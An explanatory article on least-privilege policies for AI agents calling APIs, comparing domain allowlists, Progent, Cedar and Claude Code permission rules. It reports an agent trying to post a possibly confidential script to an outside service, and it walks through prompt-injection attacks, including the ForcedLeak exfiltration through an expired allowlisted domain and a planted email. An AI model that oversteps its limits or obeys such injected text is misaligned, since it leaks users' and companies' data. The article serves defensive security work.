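# Least-privilege policies for AI agents that call internal and external APIs

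## Agent API calls and the rule that outside endpoints need approval

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by issuing tool calls, structured requests that other software executes. Many of these requests go to web APIs (application programming interfaces), the addresses at which one program accepts requests from another. An agent that chases unpaid invoices might read them from the company's billing API, look up a contact in the customer database and send a reminder through an outside email service. Software outside the model enforces a policy, a set of rules that gives each call a verdict of allow, ask (hold the call until a person approves it) or deny.

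One common policy lets agents call the company's own domains without approval but requires approval for calls to any other domain. The list of destinations that need no approval is called an allowlist. Every major agent vendor offers some form of domain allowlist, according to *What domains should I add to my allowlist*, a guide by the security firm PromptArmor.

Acme is an invented company whose hosts all have names ending in acme.example. No real company can own such a name, because *Reserved Top Level DNS Names* (Eastlake and Panitz, 1999) sets aside .example and a few other endings for testing and documentation.

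### How an agent calls an API

Acme gives its agent a general-purpose tool named http_request. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes tool use in five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model returns a tool call, which contains a tool name and arguments. The application runs code with those arguments, then sends the output back to the model. The model returns either a final answer or more tool calls, which the application handles the same way. The model only produces text and, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "never runs anything on its own."

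Here is one call, a search for a customer's overdue invoices:

```json
{
  "name": "http_request",
  "arguments": {
    "method": "POST",
    "url": "https://api.acme.example:8443/v1/invoices/search?status=overdue",
    "headers": { "Content-Type": "application/json" },
    "body": { "customer_id": 4417 }
  }
}
```

The method states the kind of request: POST submits data, while GET only fetches it. The headers describe the request (here, the format of its data) and the body holds the data itself. All of this together, read as text, is the payload. The URL has parts of its own:

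| Part | In this call | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | https | Names the protocol |
| Host | api.acme.example | Names the machine to contact |
| Port | 8443 | Picks out one service on that machine |
| Path | /v1/invoices/search | Identifies a resource there |
| Query | status=overdue | Narrows the request |

The labels come from the standard for URL syntax, *Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)* (Berners-Lee et al., 2005). The host and port are part of the authority, which starts after the double slash and runs to the next slash, question mark or number sign. An authority can also include user information before the host, separated by an @ sign, and a URL can end with a fragment after a number sign, but this URL has neither. Host names are case-insensitive, so API.ACME.EXAMPLE is the same host.

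An endpoint is the combination of host, port, path and method, so a GET request to the path above would address a different endpoint on the same host.

With http_request, the model chooses the destination. OpenAI's strict mode reliably makes a call match the tool's declared format, but a url field that accepts text accepts any URL. Acme could instead build a narrow tool, such as find_overdue_invoices, whose code fixes the URL so that the model supplies only a customer number. OpenAI similarly advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. The general tool can reach a new API without new code, but something other than the tool's design has to limit where requests go.

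The application can enforce that limit after the model returns a call and before executing it, while the call is still only text that the application can inspect, hold or refuse. However, Anthropic runs web search, web fetching and code execution on its own servers, and those operations have usually finished by the time the customer's application sees them.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

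The output of a tool goes back to the model as more text. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes the agent's context as a growing record of the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and all tool calls and their results. The model receives the whole record at each step, and any part of it can influence the next action. When Acme's agent reads a customer's email, the customer's words join the same record as Acme's instructions.

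Prompt injection exploits this by using text in material the agent reads to steer the agent into acting for someone other than its user. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email looks like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. Partway down, it tells any AI assistant processing the inbox to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system", and says the assistant has "full authorization" to do so. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails.

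The attacker in that case wanted to exfiltrate data, meaning to send it to someone not entitled to it. An agent can also do this without an attacker. Anthropic describes a coding agent that tried to share a script for debugging by posting it to GitHub Gist, an outside service for sharing code snippets. A safety check blocked the command because the user might have considered the script confidential.

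Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, an older flaw in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers have largely fixed SQL injection by using a query format that prevents the database engine from interpreting input as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that no equivalent fix exists for language models. A model makes no internal distinction between instructions and data; it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. David C recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and designing the system to limit the harm.

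The phrase "confused deputy" comes from a story Hardy tells in *The Confused Deputy* about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records. A confused deputy is a program tricked in this way into using its own authority for another party. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own permission and its user's, and no way to keep them apart. Hardy also considered having the compiler check file names for suspicious directories, but rejected the idea because users had legitimate reasons to name files in other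 directories.

Acme's agent is in the same position as the compiler. Suppose Acme's application sends the company's credentials with each request to the billing API. The credentials work whether the request began with an employee's instruction or with a sentence in a stranger's email.

### Least privilege and enforced limits

The usual way to restrain a program that might misuse its authority is to give it less. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles, two of which apply directly to agents. Least privilege means that every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They said its main benefit is to limit the damage from an accident or error. The other principle is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." A limit that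 covers only some of the routes to an object violates complete mediation, however strict it is on those routes.

Kim and colleagues observe that current agents by default have full access to all their tools and data and can call any tool at any time. Narrowing that access to least privilege is harder than it is for ordinary software. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs permission only to open the issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right set of permissions changes. A phone app's developer can work out a list of permissions from the app's fixed purpose, but an agent has only the latest request to go on. A rule based on company domains avoids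 this difficulty by ignoring the task, so an agent that needs one invoice gets the same access as an agent that needs fifty.

A system prompt instruction such as "never send data outside Acme" may well help, but nothing in the application stops a call that violates it. The model receives the instruction as text in the same input as the attacker's text. The security vendor Reco tested an agent running on Anthropic's Fable model. The agent's system prompt said to treat the contents of records as data and never to follow instructions found there. A note planted in one record directed the agent to look up an unrelated company's deals, and the agent made the query.

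Models have become much harder to fool. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports results for Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model from mid-2026. In a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the preceding model, and in 129 browser scenarios they never succeeded. These are large gains, but they don't show that attacks will always fail. Even if the browser scenarios were a random sample of attacks, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level, and attackers don't choose their attacks at random. Christodorescu and colleagues argue more generally that training a model never to do something gives only a probabilistic guarantee, which depends on the input. If a check correctly refuses 99% of unauthorized requests, an attacker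 can still look for the 1% that it allows.

AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* states that prompt instructions alone are insufficient for authorization. It recommends a deterministic check outside the model before a tool runs, so that the same call gets the same result however the agent arrived at it. For calls that need human review, AWS recommends that the software executing the call wait for approval, rather than relying on the model to request it.

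### The rule and the case for it

Acme's rule is short:

- If a call goes to one of Acme's own API hosts, allow it.
- Otherwise, ask.

An endpoint is internal if the policy treats it as Acme's own, and external otherwise. Real policies also include outright denials, an order in which rules apply, and often a default that refuses any call no rule permits, but these two lines contain the main idea.

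Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a version of the idea in its auto mode, where a classifier blocks actions it judges destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Companies describe their trusted repositories, storage and internal domains, and the classifier uses these descriptions to decide what counts as external: "any destination not listed is a potential exfiltration target." The list's stated purpose is to stop the classifier from blocking routine internal operations. Unlike auto mode, Acme's rule applies a fixed test to the host instead of relying on a model's judgment, and it sends doubtful calls to a person.

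The case for Acme's rule is good. Much of an internal agent's work is calling the company's own systems, and asking a person to approve each call would take more time than the agent saves. The rule requires approval only for calls to outside endpoints, which are the calls attackers most want an agent to make. OpenAI reports that attacks on ChatGPT most often try to make it send secret information from a conversation to a malicious third party. OpenAI's defence resembles the second line of Acme's rule. When ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, the system either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission.

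The rule also applies whether or not anyone recognizes an attack. According to OpenAI, filters that try to separate malicious text from ordinary text usually miss fully developed attacks, because the task amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. However persuasive the restructuring email was, a call sending the employee's details to an address outside Acme would still have to wait for approval.

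Ordinary mistakes in the list tend to be safe. If an administrator forgets to list an internal host, calls to it wait for needless approval, and somebody soon complains. The dangerous error is a false allow, where an external call goes through without approval, which may produce no complaint at all. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred mechanisms that grant explicit permission because a mistake in one tends to refuse access, and people notice. Acme's "ask" is an example of what they called a "prescript", a rule that creates an opportunity for human judgment before access.

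### Five premises

The rule promises that no call will leak data or do serious harm unless a person has knowingly accepted the risk. That promise rests on five premises:

1. **Hosts under the company's names are under its control.** The rule sees a name such as api.acme.example and infers that Acme runs whatever answers there.
2. **The check reads the call's true destination.** The host that the check approves must be the machine that receives the request, whether the check takes the URL apart or merely searches the payload for a trusted name.
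3. **Every outgoing request meets the check.** This is complete mediation applied to the network. It has to cover any tool that can send a request, including tools whose names do not mention HTTP.
4. **A call to a permitted host discloses nothing to outsiders and does no unacceptable damage.** The rule allows these calls without looking at what they contain or what they change.
5. **The person asked decides well.** The approver must understand what the call would send and where, and must refuse when refusal is right.

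Together, the premises imply the conclusion. Every request the agent causes goes through the check (3), which identifies the request's real destination (2). If the host has one of Acme's names, Acme controls it (1), and the call is harmless enough to proceed without approval (4). If the host has any other name, a person makes a good decision about whether to allow the call (5).

The argument holds only if all five are true, and different people affect whether they are. Whoever manages Acme's domain names can make the first false without changing the agent. The second depends on the programmer who wrote the check, and the third on everyone who adds a tool or opens a network route. Even a check that identified every destination correctly would not establish the last two, which concern what Acme's own APIs do with a request and what a person does with an approval screen.

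## How a policy decides each call

A policy is a function. Its inputs are the facts about a call, and its output is a single verdict:

```
policy(caller, tool, method, host, path, arguments) → allow, ask or deny
```

The tool call for Acme's invoice search contains all of these except the caller, which is the agent or the employee it is working for. Acme's rule uses only the host. A stricter policy could also limit the agent to certain paths, or allow GET requests and hold POST requests for approval.

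Some of these inputs are more trustworthy than others. The AWS post *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* points out that facts about the user come from a login token, which the model cannot alter, while the arguments come from the model's tool call. So a policy can use an argument to limit a call, but not as proof of anything. If http_request had an argument named manager_approved, a model under an attacker's influence could set it to true.

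### Defaults and conflicting rules

People usually write a policy as a list of rules, each with a condition and a verdict. A call may match no rule, or several rules with different verdicts, so the policy must define the outcome in both cases.

When no rule matches a call, the policy applies its default. Under default deny, it refuses the call. Acme's rule defaults to ask instead, which sends the call to an approver. This makes sense for http_request, since the agent may have good reason to call an unlisted host, but less sense for a tool that nobody has considered. If a developer adds a tool that issues refunds and forgets to update the policy, refund calls go to an approver who expected to judge web addresses. Acme would do better to deny calls to any tool that no rule mentions and ask only about http_request calls to unlisted hosts.

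One way to settle conflicts is first-match evaluation: read the list from the top and stop at the first rule that fits. Take this list:

1. Allow any call to api.acme.example.
2. Deny any DELETE request.
3. Ask about everything else.

A DELETE request to api.acme.example matches the top rule, so the policy allows it and never reaches the ban on deletion. Swapping the top two rules would block the request. Rule order is part of the policy, so someone who adds a rule in the wrong place can disable another rule without editing it.

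The alternative is to rank the verdicts. If deny always overrides ask, and ask always overrides allow, the order of the list no longer matters, so the policy denies the DELETE request wherever its rule appears. Ranking makes exceptions harder to write, though. A first-match list can put a narrow "allow" above a broad "ask", but under ranked verdicts the broad "ask" always overrides it. All three designs below rank their verdicts in some way, so Acme has to account for this when it writes its rule.

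To keep the examples short, assume that Acme has changed http_request to take the method, host, path and body as separate text arguments. The tool's own code adds the port and headers and builds the URL. (A tool that accepts a whole URL needs a step that extracts the host, which a later section covers.) Acme has two internal hosts, api.acme.example and crm.acme.example, and its agent sometimes needs an outside email service at api.mailer.example.

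### Progent

Progent is a research system that checks each tool call before it runs (Shi, He and colleagues, *Progent*, 2025). Each Progent rule has an effect (allow or forbid), a tool name, conditions on that tool's arguments, and a fallback. The arguments have types, such as number or string. A condition can compare an argument with a fixed value, check whether it is in a list, measure an array's length, or match text against a pattern. Rules can combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not".

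When the agent makes a call, Progent does the following:

1. It selects the rules that name the tool.
2. It moves the forbid rules ahead of the allow rules.
3. It goes through the rules and stops at the first one whose conditions are all true. An allow rule lets the call run unchanged. A forbid rule replaces the call with the rule's fallback.
4. If no rule applies, it blocks the call and runs a default fallback.

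A fallback can stop the agent, ask the user what to do next, or return an error message to the model so that it can try something else. The second option gives Progent an "ask" verdict, although its rules have only two effects. In the paper's notation, with line breaks added, Acme's rule looks like this:

```
allow http_request
  when { host in ["api.acme.example", "crm.acme.example"] }

forbid http_request
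  when { not (host in ["api.acme.example", "crm.acme.example"]) },
  fallback request user inspection
```

A call to api.acme.example runs because it meets the allow rule's condition and not the forbid rule's. A call to api.mailer.example meets the forbid rule's condition, so the user decides whether it runs. Any tool without its own rule stays blocked.

Without the "not", a forbid rule covering every http_request call would take precedence over the allow rule and send internal calls to the user too.

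Forbid rules can also conflict with each other, though this is a smaller hazard. Suppose Acme adds a rule that forbids every DELETE request and stops the agent. A DELETE request to api.mailer.example now matches both that rule and the existing forbid rule that prompts the user. Progent's algorithm ranks forbid above allow but does not rank forbid rules against each other, so the one that comes first determines what happens. Acme should put rules that refuse a call outright above the one that prompts the user.

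### Cedar in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Cedar is an open-source policy language from AWS. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, uses it at a gateway between the agent and its tools. AWS made the feature generally available in March 2026.

A Cedar rule either permits or forbids. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, the gateway allows a request only if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does, so a gateway whose policy engine contains no rules refuses everything. The order of the rules has no effect. Each rule names a principal (the caller), an action (the tool) and a resource (the gateway), and AWS's *Schema constraints* adds that conditions can read the tool's arguments under the name context.input. The internal half of Acme's rule fits easily:

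```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Web___http_request",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"ACME-GATEWAY-ARN"
)
when {
  ["api.acme.example", "crm.acme.example"]
    .contains(context.input.host)
};
```

(The text in capitals stands for the identifier that AWS assigns to Acme's gateway.)

Cedar can't express the other half because it can only allow or deny a call, not require approval for it. No permit rule matches a call to api.mailer.example, so the gateway denies it. Acme has to build the approval step around that denial.

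Since August 2026 AWS has offered a way to do this inside the policy. Its newer language, Dogwood, accepts every valid Cedar policy and adds conditions on what has already happened in the agent's session. The decision still has only two outcomes. As InfoQ (2026) explains, Dogwood looks up the session's history first and passes the result to Cedar as one more fact about the request. An example in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a sale of shares only if someone approved the same stock and the same number of shares within the previous hour. Acme can adapt it:

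```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Web___http_request",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"ACME-GATEWAY-ARN"
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
  AgentCore::Action::"Web___request_approval"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.method: context.input.method,
    input.host: context.input.host,
    input.path: context.input.path,
    input.body: context.input.body,
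    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

Acme would have to write the request_approval tool, which shows the proposed call to a person and returns that person's answer. Acme also needs a plain permit rule for request_approval. Otherwise the gateway would deny the request for approval and record it as an error, and only a successful response satisfies this condition.

The agent tries to call api.mailer.example, and the policy denies the call. The agent then calls request_approval with the same arguments. After a person approves, the agent repeats the original call, which now matches the second permit rule. If the agent forgets to request approval, the call stays denied.

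Several details decide whether this really amounts to approval of one call:

- **Every argument has to match.** If the condition compared only the host, approving one harmless email would open api.mailer.example to any message for the next hour.
- **An approval lasts for the whole hour unless the rule ends it sooner.** AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a single-use version, which requires that the protected tool has not completed a call since the approval. Copied as it stands, it would misfire at Acme, where internal and external calls use the same tool. An invoice lookup between the approval and the email would use up the approval. Acme would need to count only completed calls to the approved host.
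- **Single use depends on a recorded success.** The gateway records a response shortly after a call completes, so two identical calls sent at nearly the same moment could both pass. A call that ends in an error doesn't use up the approval either, even if the outside server received the data before it failed.
- **The caller supplies the session ID.** AWS warns that a caller can escape a limit on the number of calls by starting a new session. For approvals the same property is harmless, since a new session starts with none.

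Acme must also avoid adding a forbid rule for external hosts as an extra precaution. A forbid rule overrides any permit, so approvals for external calls could never take effect. External calls must instead be denied by default, so that a later permit can allow them.

AWS's *Human-in-the-loop claims processing with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* also describes two ways to handle approval outside the policy language. A workflow service can pause at a checkpoint until a person approves, or custom code in the path of each call can decide when to escalate. The same post uses a Cedar forbid rule to send benefit cases with changed incomes to a caseworker, but the rule only blocks the agent's decision. Other software has to send the case to a person.

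By contrast, the agent platform RunAgents has all three verdicts in one engine. According to its *Policy Model*, deny overrides approval_required, which overrides allow, and the default is deny. The platform also refuses any call to a host that isn't registered as a tool. Acme could register the email service with the tag "external", require approval for that tag, and allow its own hosts by URL. That gives the right verdict for every registered host, but the agent can't request approval to call a newly discovered one.

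### Claude Code and the general "ask" rule

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. The first match decides the call, even if another matching rule is more specific.

Its built-in WebFetch tool, which fetches web pages, accepts rules about domains. Someone translating Acme's rule might write these settings:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
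    "allow": [
      "WebFetch(domain:api.acme.example)",
      "WebFetch(domain:crm.acme.example)"
    ],
    "ask": ["WebFetch"]
  }
}
```

These rules make Claude Code ask the user about every fetch, although they were meant to allow the two internal hosts and ask only about the rest. The ask rule "WebFetch" names no domain, so it matches every fetch. Claude Code checks ask rules before allow rules, so the allow rules never take effect.

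Deleting the ask rule fixes this. In Manual mode, where Claude Code asks the user directly, it still prompts for a fetch that matches no rule.

| Fetch from | With the general ask rule | Without it, in Manual mode |
|---|---|---|
| api.acme.example | ask | allow |
| api.mailer.example | ask | ask |

In Progent, Acme could write a condition for "any host except these". Anthropic's documented syntax for WebFetch rules supports wildcards but not this kind of exception, so Acme has to rely on the default prompt for the second half of its rule.

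The default prompt is weaker than an ask rule because other settings can change it. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the call in place of the user. In bypassPermissions mode, Claude Code skips permission prompts. Companies can also install hooks, their own programs that run before a tool call. A hook can skip the default prompt but can't override an ask rule. A user who answers a prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again" saves an allow rule for that domain without an administrator's involvement.

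Acme can close most of these gaps. Its administrators can disable auto mode and bypassPermissions, and make centrally managed settings the only source of permission rules. They can also write a hook that checks the host and forces a prompt for anything outside Acme, an exception the rule syntax can't express.

None of this covers Acme's own http_request tool. If Acme connects it to Claude Code through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to tools, a rule in a settings file can name the tool but not its arguments. Acme could allow all http_request calls or prompt for all of them, but would need a hook to treat hosts differently. WebFetch rules also don't limit shell commands. An agent with shell access can reach the same addresses with a program such as curl, which is subject to different rules.

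### Policies that change with the task

Acme's rule gives every task the same access, while Progent was designed to use a narrower policy that fits each task. A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request and may propose changes as the agent learns more. For example, if a user asks the agent to email a customer whose address is in the customer database, the rules can't name the address until the agent has looked it up.

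Using a language model to update the policy puts the model back into the security decision, and some of the text it reads may come from an attacker. Progent limits this exposure in two ways. First, the model decides whether an update might be needed from the user's request and the latest tool call, without seeing the call's result. It reads the result and drafts a new policy only if the answer is yes. Second, a separate program compares the new policy with the old one.

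A(P) is the set of all calls that policy P allows. The new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) is contained in or equal to A(P). Otherwise it is an expansion. Progent applies narrowings automatically, but expansions need approval.

There are too many possible calls to check one by one, so Progent turns each policy into a logical formula. A policy allows a call when none of its forbid conditions is true and at least one of its allow conditions is true. Progent then checks whether every call that satisfies the formula for P′ also satisfies the formula for P. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical constraints, can do this by looking for a call that P′ allows and P does not.

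Suppose the current policy for one of Acme's tasks has a single rule:

```
allow http_request when { host == "api.acme.example" }
```

The model proposes to restrict it to reading:

```
allow http_request
  when { host == "api.acme.example" and method == "GET" }
```

Every call that the new rule allows was already permitted, so no counterexample exists and Progent applies the narrowing. Now suppose that the model has read a stranger's email and proposes this instead:

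```
allow http_request
  when { host in ["api.acme.example", "api.mailer.example"] }
```

This is an expansion because any call to api.mailer.example is a counterexample, whether the change was justified or resulted from a deceptive email. Replacing api.acme.example with crm.acme.example would also be an expansion, because the new policy would allow calls that the old one refused, even though it would be no larger. Acme's domain rule would let the agent switch freely between those two hosts.

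Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of allowed calls can only stay the same or shrink between approvals. Even with this guarantee, the initial policy may be too broad, or someone may wrongly approve an expansion.

AWS has a comparable tool for Cedar, and one of its examples shows why a solver is useful. The original policy permits bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. An edit narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The new policy therefore permits a discount on an order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old policy refused, even though adding a condition looks like tightening. The tool reports the new policy as "more permissive".

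Acme could combine its company-wide rule with task policies, since Progent supports fixed rules that hold across all tasks. Progent checks the fixed rules first and applies the task policy only to calls that no fixed rule covers. If Acme's "allow internal hosts" is a fixed rule, it allows every internal call, and the task policy can't restrict any of them. To get least privilege for internal calls, Acme should keep only the rule forbidding external hosts as a fixed rule and leave internal calls to the task policy.

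### How well Progent worked

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks that hide malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. AgentDojo has banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, while ASB (Agent Security Bench) has ten scenarios and five attack templates. OpenAI's GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the policies. According to the May 2026 version of the paper, 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% succeeded with it. On ASB, Progent lowered the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it.

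Those headline figures come from a setting in which Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver check therefore blocked nothing in these runs, and the improvement came from the rules that the model wrote. On AgentDojo, the paper compares four settings:

| Setting | What happens to the policy | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Disable Update | The initial policy stays fixed | 2.5% |
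| Auto-Deny | Progent applies narrowings and refuses expansions | Slightly under 1.0% |
| Auto-Approve | Progent applies narrowings and expansions | 1.0% |
| Manual Approval | A person reviews the initial policy and every expansion | 0% |

Most of the benefit comes from the initial policy, which the model writes before it has read anything an attacker could control. The difference between Auto-Deny and Auto-Approve is small, so on these attacks the solver check added little to what well-written rules had achieved. The check is valuable as a guarantee against attacks that do fool the policy-writing model. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks aimed at that model, including injected text telling it to permit more tools, and attack success rates rose only slightly.

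The 0% for Manual Approval is a best case for human review, based on the assumption that the reviewer has strong security awareness, would never grant unrestricted use of a money-transfer tool, and would reject a malicious address. A later section covers how real people handle approvals.

Only 6% of policy updates were expansions that needed approval, which is encouraging for anyone worried about constant interruptions. However, this is a share of updates, not of tool calls. The other 94% can also include proposals that changed nothing, because an identical policy counts as a narrowing.

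Rules about arguments did better than rules about whole tools. One competing defense asked a model to pick the tools a task needs and removed the rest. That defense let more attacks through and blocked more legitimate work, because it could only allow or remove whole tools. Acme's http_request is an extreme case because nearly every task needs it and the safety of a call depends almost entirely on the arguments.

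The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are much harder to attack successfully, so 39.9% is too high a starting point for an agent built today. The proportional reduction may carry over better. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, Progent cut the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. With Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the rate fell from 4.8% to 0.3%. Results also varied with the model that wrote the policies. All those tested kept the rate below 5%, but only the best reached 1%.

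On ASB, most attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools and seemed relevant to the task. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could spot these attacks without knowing in advance which tools to trust. Handwritten rules based on that knowledge reduced the attack success rate to 0%. Acme's list of internal hosts already contains this kind of knowledge, which a model writing policies from the user's request alone would have to guess.

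Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs. Shi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who tricks an agent into preferring the attacker's product among several valid options. They excluded two such attacks, which steered the agent to a different hotel, from their AgentDojo tests. At Acme, an employee might ask the agent to compare three suppliers' quotes and place an order through the purchasing API. If hidden text in one quote leads the agent to choose that supplier, the order still goes to the right host with the right method and valid arguments, so any policy that lets the agent do its job will allow it.

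## What makes an endpoint internal

Acme's rule allows a call if the host has one of Acme's names. Its first premise is that Acme controls whatever answers at those names. But "internal" can mean at least four things:

- **Name.** The host's name falls under a domain that Acme registered. api.acme.example qualifies because it ends in acme.example.
- **Address.** The host has an address in a private network range. Before software can connect to a host, the domain name system (DNS) has to turn its name into a numeric address. Addresses that start with 10 or 192.168, and some that start with 172, only work inside a private network, so computers on the public internet can't connect to them directly.
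- **Operator.** Acme runs the service.
- **Readers.** Only Acme's people can read what the agent sends there.

Whether a call leaks data depends on who can read the data. Software can't determine from a request who that is or who runs the service, because those facts depend on contracts, accounts and access settings. It can only check the endpoint's name by comparing text and its address by looking it up. Acme's rule therefore uses the name as evidence of who runs the service, and uses that in turn as evidence of who can read the data.

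### Six hard cases

| Host | Acme's name? | Private address? | Acme runs it? | Only Acme can read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| api.acme.example, a public API | Yes | No | Yes | Usually |
| support.acme.example, a vendor's help desk | Yes | No | No | No |
| acme-files.cloud.example, Acme's account on a shared cloud domain | No | No | Partly | If Acme sets it up that way |
| 10.0.8.15, a contractor's server on Acme's private network | No | Yes | No | No |
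| promo.acme.example, a forgotten name for a cancelled cloud service | Yes | No | No | No |
| acme-events.example, a listed domain whose registration has lapsed | Not any more | No | No | No |

None of the six endpoints is internal in all four senses. The public API comes closest, but anyone on the internet can connect to it. Running a service also doesn't guarantee that only Acme can read its contents. If Acme ran a public customer forum, everyone could see anything the agent posted there.

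An endpoint on a company's own domain can still be run by a vendor. The most common example is the help desk, since companies often put a vendor's product under their own domain so that customers see a familiar address. Freshdesk, a help desk vendor, lets companies do this. It also has a setting that warns support staff about links to unapproved domains, but it counts the company's own portal domain as verified, and nobody can remove or block a verified domain. Trusting the portal domain makes sense for links in support replies, but an agent that sends an internal pricing memo to support.acme.example has given it to a vendor, and perhaps to the customer who opened the ticket.

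Acme's rule has the opposite problem with the cloud account. It requires approval every time because the host name belongs to the cloud provider, even though Acme controls the account's contents and can keep other customers out. Acme can fix this by listing the full host name if the provider gives each customer a separate one. If customers share a host, listing it would mean trusting all of them.

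A rule based on private addresses would work less well for the calls in this table, because it would hold calls to Acme's own public API and allow calls to the contractor's server.

### Subdomain takeover

The forgotten promotion site is dangerous because someone else may be able to take it over. Microsoft describes subdomain takeover in three stages, which would look like this at Acme:

1. **Creation.** Acme's marketing team sets up a site on a cloud service, which gives it the name acme-promo.cloud.example. The team adds a CNAME, a DNS record that makes one name an alias for another, so that visitors to promo.acme.example reach the site.
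2. **Deprovisioning.** The promotion ends and the team deletes the site but forgets the CNAME. The alias is now "dangling", meaning that it points to a name nobody is using.
3. **Takeover.** A stranger opens an account with the same cloud provider and creates a site with the abandoned name. Requests to promo.acme.example now go to the stranger.

The stranger never needs access to Acme's DNS. Acme still owns acme.example, and its DNS records are still as its staff set them. The problem is that Acme still has the alias but has given up the target it points to.

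HTTPS doesn't protect against this. Microsoft notes that someone who controls the subdomain can apply for a valid certificate for it, so the agent's connection would look normal. An attacker would then only have to get the agent to send something to promo.acme.example, perhaps by injecting an instruction into an email. A rule that allows every name under acme.example would permit the call. If Acme's application attached credentials to every request to an Acme host, the attacker would receive those too.

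Large technology companies also make this mistake. DigiCert (2025), a certificate issuer, reports that Microsoft's identityhelp.microsoft.com and data.teams.microsoft.com were vulnerable because their DNS records pointed to unclaimed services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

Whether the last stage works depends on the provider. *Detecting and Measuring Security Implications of Entangled Domain Verification in CDN* (2024) describes a test for content delivery networks, which serve websites from many locations. The researchers set up a domain from one account, deleted the service, and then tried to claim the domain from a second account. A provider that requires new proof of ownership would block the second claim.

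Azure App Service offers such a proof. The customer adds a DNS record containing a verification ID, and no other Azure customer can then attach that domain to a site. A stranger could still create a site under the abandoned Azure name but wouldn't receive the domain's traffic. Azure also has "alias records", which work with only some services and become empty when the customer deletes the service they point to. For its older "classic" cloud services, Azure temporarily reserves a deleted name for the original customer.

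These features help, but the simplest remedy is to delete the cloud service last. Acme should first take the host off the agent's allowlist, then remove the DNS record. Microsoft suggests putting a delete lock on any service with a custom DNS name, to remind staff to remove the record before deleting the service.

### Lapsed domains and ForcedLeak

A company still owns its domain after a subdomain takeover, but loses it when the registration lapses. Even an exact allowlist entry can then permit calls to a domain that a stranger controls.

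Suppose Acme registers acme-events.example for a conference and adds it to the agent's allowlist. Two years later, the person who ran the conference has left and nobody renews the domain. After a grace period, the registry deletes the registration, and a stranger registers the name. The domain is still on the allowlist, so the check finds an exact match for the host and allows the call.

In 2025 the security firm Noma demonstrated this kind of failure in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. Noma called the vulnerability ForcedLeak, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that it received a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. It affected companies that used Web-to-Lead, a feature that copies details from a public web form into Salesforce's customer database. The attack went as follows:

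1. The attacker submitted a form with instructions hidden in the description field.
2. An employee later asked the agent an ordinary question about the new lead.
3. The agent read the description and followed the hidden instructions along with the employee's.
4. It looked up sensitive information about other leads in the database.
5. Its answer included an image whose web address contained that information. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the data to the attacker's server.

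Salesforce defended against step 5 with a Content Security Policy, a list of places the browser may load images from. But the list still included my-salesforce-cms.com, whose registration had expired. Noma registered the domain, which was for sale for as little as $5, and, as Willison recounts, received lead data in its server logs.

*Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) quotes Noma's account at length. Noma said that "the expired domain retains its trusted status while being under malicious control." It also blamed weak limits on what the agent could query, poor filtering of the form's fields, and how easily employees' questions could be predicted, but said that exfiltration "would have been impossible" without getting past the Content Security Policy.

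This case is good evidence for using domain allowlists and for keeping them current. The agent had already obeyed the attacker and retrieved the data, but the browser would have blocked the image if the list had not contained one stale entry. The list belonged to a browser rather than an agent's policy, but Acme's list would fail for the same reason if it included a lapsed domain.

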